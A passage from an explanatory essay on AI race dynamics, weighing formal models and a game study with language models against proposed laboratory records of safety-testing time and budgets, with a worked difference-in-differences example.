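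So these formal models are not evidence that publishing attracts investment, and until someone compares them with data, they are also poor evidence about how much care real laboratories take. Researchers have begun to collect such data from games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played simplified AI races, with human players as a benchmark. The language models differed in how they responded to risk and to their position in the race, and those that could recall the rules didn't always keep track of the game. The paper calls its findings exploratory, and because the games involved no real money or real disaster, they are weak evidence of how a company like OpenAI would decide.

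Records from the laboratories would be much better. For each major model, a researcher would need to know how many days passed between the end of training and release, how many of those days went to safety testing, and how many people did the testing. The researcher could then see how these figures changed when a competitor published an unexpectedly good score, and compare laboratories that learned they were nearly level with those that were far ahead or far behind.

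Suppose that testing time falls from 60 days to 40 in laboratories that have just discovered a close rival, and from 60 to 55 in the others. The difference-in-differences estimate is that discovering a close rival shortened testing by 15 days. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict a fall like this, while Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would predict a large one only if small advantages decide the race. Testing also gets faster as laboratories automate it, so the researcher would have to check what the tests covered before concluding that laboratories had taken less care.

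The same records should include budgets. If a laboratory adds computing power after seeing a rival's score and does the same amount of testing, publication attracted investment. If it cuts testing while its budget stays the same, it raced. Companies already hold most of this information. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could collect it without publishing anything about how the models work.
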